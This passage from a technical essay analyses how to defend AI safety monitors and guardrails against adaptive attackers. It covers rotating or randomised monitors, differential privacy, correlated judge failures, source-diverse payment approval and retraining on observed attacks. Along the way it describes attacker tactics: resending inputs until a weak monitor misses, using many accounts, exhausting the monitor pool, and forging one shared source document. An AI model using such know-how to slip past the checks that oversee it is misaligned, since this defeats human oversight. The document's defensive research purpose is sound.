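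Returning only a verdict, without a score, restricts the attacker much more. According to Aithal and Li, attacks that see only labels need more than 2.5 million queries per image, compared with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 for attacks that see scores. These figures are from 2021 and apply to image classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute's later search succeeded against language-model filters while seeing only verdicts. But hiding scores has almost no effect on ordinary chat users. It mainly hurts developers who build on the classifier and want to set their own thresholds. Hiding the reasons for a flag does more harm, because agents that don't know which rule they broke make more blind retries.

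Delaying the verdict reduces how often a submitter can use one answer to choose the next input. If verdicts arrived once a day, a search of 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, would take almost three years, even if the submitter tested many variants each day. Nobody would use a chat service that took a day to reply, so long delays are practical only for slow jobs such as checking a large set of training data.

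A monitor that silently records its flags and lets every action go ahead gives the submitter no feedback. It also prevents nothing, so it is suitable only where someone can undo the damage. A chat service could hide a flag by giving a vague, harmless answer instead of a refusal. Submitters would find it harder to tell whether the filter had caught them, but honest users flagged by mistake would get a useless answer and might not realise that rewording the question could help.

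## Rotating monitors and choosing among them at random

Noise makes each answer less informative. A developer can also make old answers go out of date by training several monitors and changing which one checks requests. How much this helps depends on how the developer switches between them and whether a new monitor misses the same inputs as the old one.

### Four arrangements

The simplest option is to replace the monitor on a schedule, such as once a week. In the earlier example, the inputs that submitters settled on passed 60% of the time. Replacing the monitor removes the 15 percentage points due to overfitting, but the attacker starts the new week with inputs that still pass 45% of the time. The schedule is also not adjusted for how much an attacker learns between replacements, and a script that makes one attempt per second makes about 600,000 in a week.

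A developer can instead replace the monitor after a set number of answers. Suppose no harmful input passes more than one in a million possible monitors, and an attacker sees only ten answers from each monitor before submitting a final input. By the counting bound, that input passes at most 0.1% of the time, and the ten answers don't help against an independently chosen replacement. Over 100 monitors, the attacker's total chance of success could still be as high as 10%. The limit of ten also has to cover answers to all users, because attackers can use several accounts and share what they learn. A service with a million requests a day would therefore need 100,000 monitors a day.

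In the third arrangement, the service picks one monitor at random from a pool for each request. An attacker doesn't know which monitor gave an answer, but the pool stays the same, so past answers still help the attacker predict how often an input will pass.

Finally, the service can run every monitor on every request and block the request if enough of them flag it. This can produce fewer errors than a single monitor. But a fixed set of monitors with a fixed voting rule is itself a fixed monitor, so what an attacker learns from past attempts remains valid.

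### Switching only when the visible answer changes

Replacing a monitor every few answers is wasteful if most answers reveal little. The closest worked-out theory concerns streaming algorithms, which estimate some property of a long stream of data, such as how many different addresses have sent traffic through a router, while storing only a small summary, or sketch. Most of these algorithms use random numbers, and their estimates can go badly wrong if someone uses earlier estimates to choose later data. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) describes an obvious fix, running many independent copies and using each one for a single answer, which takes as many copies as there are answers.

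Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, reduce the number with a method called sketch switching:

1. The algorithm starts several copies with independent random numbers and feeds every item in the stream to all of them. One copy is active.
2. After each item, it compares the active copy's estimate with the number it last showed.
3. If the two are close, it shows the old number again.
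4. If they are not, it shows the active copy's estimate, retires that copy and activates the next one.

The algorithm reveals a copy's estimate only when it retires that copy. While the shown number stays the same, the adversary sends the same items they would send if that number were repeated forever. One could write down this whole sequence before choosing the active copy's random numbers, so the ordinary guarantee for streams fixed in advance applies.

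The number of copies needed roughly equals the number of times the true value can change noticeably. A count that never falls can grow by 10% only about 145 times between one and a million, so a few hundred copies can cover millions of answers. If items can also leave the stream, the count may switch between zero and one at every step. Woodruff and Zhou explain that the known general methods then need far more memory because the answer can change so often.

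A developer could copy the idea by replacing the monitor whenever it flags something. Each verdict concerns a different request, so the verdicts don't track one slowly changing value, but most of them are "allowed". Until a monitor's first flag, only one history is possible, in which every verdict is "allowed". The first harmful input a monitor receives either passes, with a probability of at most p, or triggers a replacement. An attacker's total chance of a first success is therefore at most p times the number of monitors used, however they choose their inputs.

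This guarantee requires many monitors. At a false flag rate of 0.05%, a million harmless requests a day would use up 500 monitors a day. Attackers could also exhaust the supply on purpose, since each blocked attempt uses up a monitor.

### Hiding the copies instead of retiring them

Hassidim and colleagues keep all the copies in use and hide the copies' random numbers with differential privacy, treating them as a database with one record per copy. The algorithm returns its old estimate until a noisy count shows that about half of the copies disagree with it. It then returns a new, randomized estimate close to the median of the copies' estimates. The randomness in both steps keeps any single copy from having much influence on the answers, so the adversary can't find data that would mislead most of these copies but not most new ones.

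The number of copies needed then grows with the square root of the number of changes. If we ignore constants and logarithms, 10,000 changes would need about 100 copies instead of 10,000. But the constants in the proof, taken at face value, give more than 100 million copies for 10,000 changes in a stream of a million items, with a 1% chance of failure. The square root is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many copies a particular system needs.

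### What 10,000 monitors would achieve

The same mathematics applies to a service that trains m monitors independently and reports, with noise, what share of them flag each input. By the earlier calculation for Gaussian noise, with monitors in place of data points, keeping every reported share within about a of the share among all possible monitors over k adaptive queries takes about this many monitors:

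m ≈ √k / a²

For 10,000 queries at a tolerance of 0.1, this gives 100/0.01, or 10,000 monitors.

Using a fresh monitor for every query would also take 10,000 monitors, but each answer would be a single monitor's verdict. Estimating a share to within 0.1 takes roughly 100 fresh monitors per query, or a million in total, so privacy reduces the number about a hundredfold. Under the formula, quadrupling the number of queries doubles the number of monitors needed, and halving the tolerance quadruples it.

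The figure of 10,000 is much less useful for planning how many monitors to deploy. With the constants in the theorems that Hassidim and colleagues cite, the guarantee would require tens of millions of monitors. Far fewer might be enough against a real attacker, because the guarantee covers attackers with unlimited computing power. The query count also has to include every user's queries, and a service with a million requests a day receives 10,000 in about 14 minutes.

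Running 10,000 monitors is practical only if each one is small. If each is a simple probe that multiplies 5,000 of a language model's internal numbers by fixed weights, all 10,000 need about 50 million multiplications per word, compared with tens of billions for a large language model. Using 10,000 language models as judges would take an impractical amount of computation.

Even with enough monitors, the guarantee covers only overfitting. Suppose the service blocks an input when the reported share is at least 30%. At most about 40% of all possible monitors would then flag an input that passes, so nobody can find one that passes this set but that most other monitors would flag. A harmful input that only 5% of possible monitors would flag still passes, and training more monitors the same way doesn't help.

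### How often two monitors miss the same input

These calculations all assume that a new monitor's errors are independent of the old one's. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. An action that got past one judge therefore had a 49% chance of getting past the other.

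Using a judge from a different vendor barely helped. Yang expressed each joint miss rate as the number of independent layers that would produce it. Any two of the four main judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and pairing them with a judge from another company, DeepSeek, gave 1.3 to 1.4.

Changing the mechanism helped much more. A set of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions, but the patterns and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their errors were independent. Such a pair was equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1 layers. However, these tests had no adaptive attacker, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. The patterns also missed 53% of the actions in a collection about cloud systems, which they were not designed for, so pairing them with a judge would help less there.

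Some of the overlap comes from the requests rather than the monitors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a language model behind seven different safeguards, one at a time. Among the six weaker safeguards, success against one was strongly correlated with success against another on the same request. But two runs of the same attack without any safeguard were correlated about as strongly. How readily the unprotected model answered each request accounted for 71% of the association. Rotating the safeguards would not change which requests the model answers readily.

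Results on whether attacks transfer between classifiers vary widely. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), small changes to harmless images made the targeted guard model flag them 76% to 86% of the time, while other guard models flagged the same images 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), text prompts generated using one language model got past several guard classifiers about 82% of the time on average.

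This is probably because the image changes exploited the internals of one model's image encoder, while the prompts used wording that many classifiers miss. Rotation should work well against the first kind of attack and badly against the second. But the image result is about false flags, and neither study tested a retrained copy of the same text monitor, which is what most developers would rotate to.

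The email contest described earlier comes closer, because attacks developed against an updated text classifier also got past the original version more often. An attacker who had learned to beat the new version would have kept much of that advantage if the organisers had switched back.

### Giving monitors different evidence

Monitors may also fail together because they read the same document. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, assigned twelve small language models to approve payments. The models came from four families, and each checked the payment against one of three sources, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. Every attack that reliably got a monitor to approve a fraudulent payment worked through one source and affected only the monitors that read it. A forged invoice could therefore fool several monitors at once, even if they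 used different models.

Zanolini therefore counted sources instead of votes and approved a payment only if monitors with at least two different sources approved it. This rule was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%.

However, the worst-case test failed because one planted note led so many monitors to block a correct payment that the monitors that still approved it all read the same source. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields, and that persuasive text cannot affect, fixed this for the attacks in the study.

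This approach needs independent records to check against. Payments have such records, but a chemistry question consists only of its text, so every monitor has to read the same source.

### One monitor per request, or all of them

Formal work on random draws, such as *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), assumes that the classifier is chosen independently of the input, so the submitter can't steer a request to a particular one. For a single attempt, the results favour random draws. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic defence, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), a random draw is never worse than the worst classifier in the pool, but averaging the classifiers' scores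 can be.

Persistent attackers get many random draws from the set of monitors. Suppose a harmful input gets past exactly one of ten monitors, and each monitor independently flags 0.5% of harmless requests. The table compares several ways to use the ten monitors.

| Arrangement | Harmful input passes on the first try | Passes at least once in 50 tries | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
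| Draw one monitor and keep it | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Draw one monitor for each request | 10% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Block if any of the ten flags | never | never | 4.9% |
| Block if at least two flag | never | never | 0.1% |

If the system picks a new monitor at random for each request, an attacker only has to resend an input until it reaches a monitor that misses it. Lucas and colleagues identified this problem for random filters in general. Assigning each account one monitor would stop repeated draws from the same account, but an attacker with 50 accounts would still get 50 draws.

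A single weak monitor can also make the whole pool much less effective against an attacker who sends fresh variants. If nine monitors miss 0.1% of the variants and the tenth misses 10%, the average miss rate is 1.09%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 67%, compared with 10% without the weak monitor. Real monitors do differ in their miss rates. In Yang's tests, one version of Claude Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and another missed 21. The second version also flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, while the first flagged only four. The two versions received the actions in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

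The 2025 survey *Guardians and Offenders* cites a 2023 defence that chose at random among several language models and reduced attack success from 37.5% to 0%. The 0% rate would hold against a persistent attacker only if no model in the pool could be made to comply. Otherwise, repeated attempts would eventually reach a model that could.

Requiring every monitor to allow a request removes the weakest-monitor problem but blocks more harmless requests. The ten monitors in the table would together block 4.9% of harmless requests if their errors were independent, but only 0.5% if they all flagged the same ones. Monitors that differ enough to rarely miss the same harmful input therefore also produce more false flags between them. Blocking only when two monitors flag a request avoids most of these extra false flags, but it lets through a harmful input that only one monitor catches.

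Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how often harmless prompts are refused when every safeguard must pass a request, using 100 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. The combination of all seven safeguards refused 83% of them, while no single safeguard refused more than 39%. Two of the safeguards changed how the model behaved, and the combination refused 23 prompts that no single safeguard refused. Attacks succeeded on 2.3% of harmful requests against the combination and 3.0% against the best single safeguard, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

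### Retraining on observed attacks

Retraining a monitor with a new random seed leaves the gaps in its training data unchanged. Adding observed attacks to that data can fill some of those gaps, including ones that led all the earlier monitors to miss the same attacks.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a commercial guardrail from the security company Sangfor. Once staff confirm a new kind of attack, language models write about 4,000 training examples from at least 30 observed or collected ones. Half of the new examples are harmful, and the rest are harmless requests in the same style or on the same subject, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block everything that looks similar. The system then concentrates the training set on examples the current guardrail misclassifies, retrains it and tests the result.

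An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps without further human help. But a script making one attempt per second could make 57,600 attempts in 16 hours, so an attacker who had already found a reliable method could get thousands of harmful answers before the update arrived.

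Defenders also can't start responding until someone notices the attack. Ming and colleagues' system looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations that are unlike its training data, and staff learn of other attacks from customers, security forums and their own testing. If a submitter needs only one harmful answer and doesn't publish the method, the attack may never appear in the training set.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing guardrails blocked as few as 12% of attacks of a kind they had not been trained on, while its own guardrail reached 100% after a median of two updates. The attacks came from a fixed set of known methods, so they did not change in response to the updates. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an automated attacker adds new strategies each round and learns which one to try after a failure, while the guardrail trains on that round's attacks.

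Repeated updates can also make a guardrail worse at what it already did well. After similar updates to handle the new attacks, AdaptiveGuard scored 85% on familiar data and Llama Guard scored 80%, on a measure that combines misses and false flags. If an update reopens an old gap, inputs that an attacker saved months earlier may work again, so a developer has to test each new version on old attacks.
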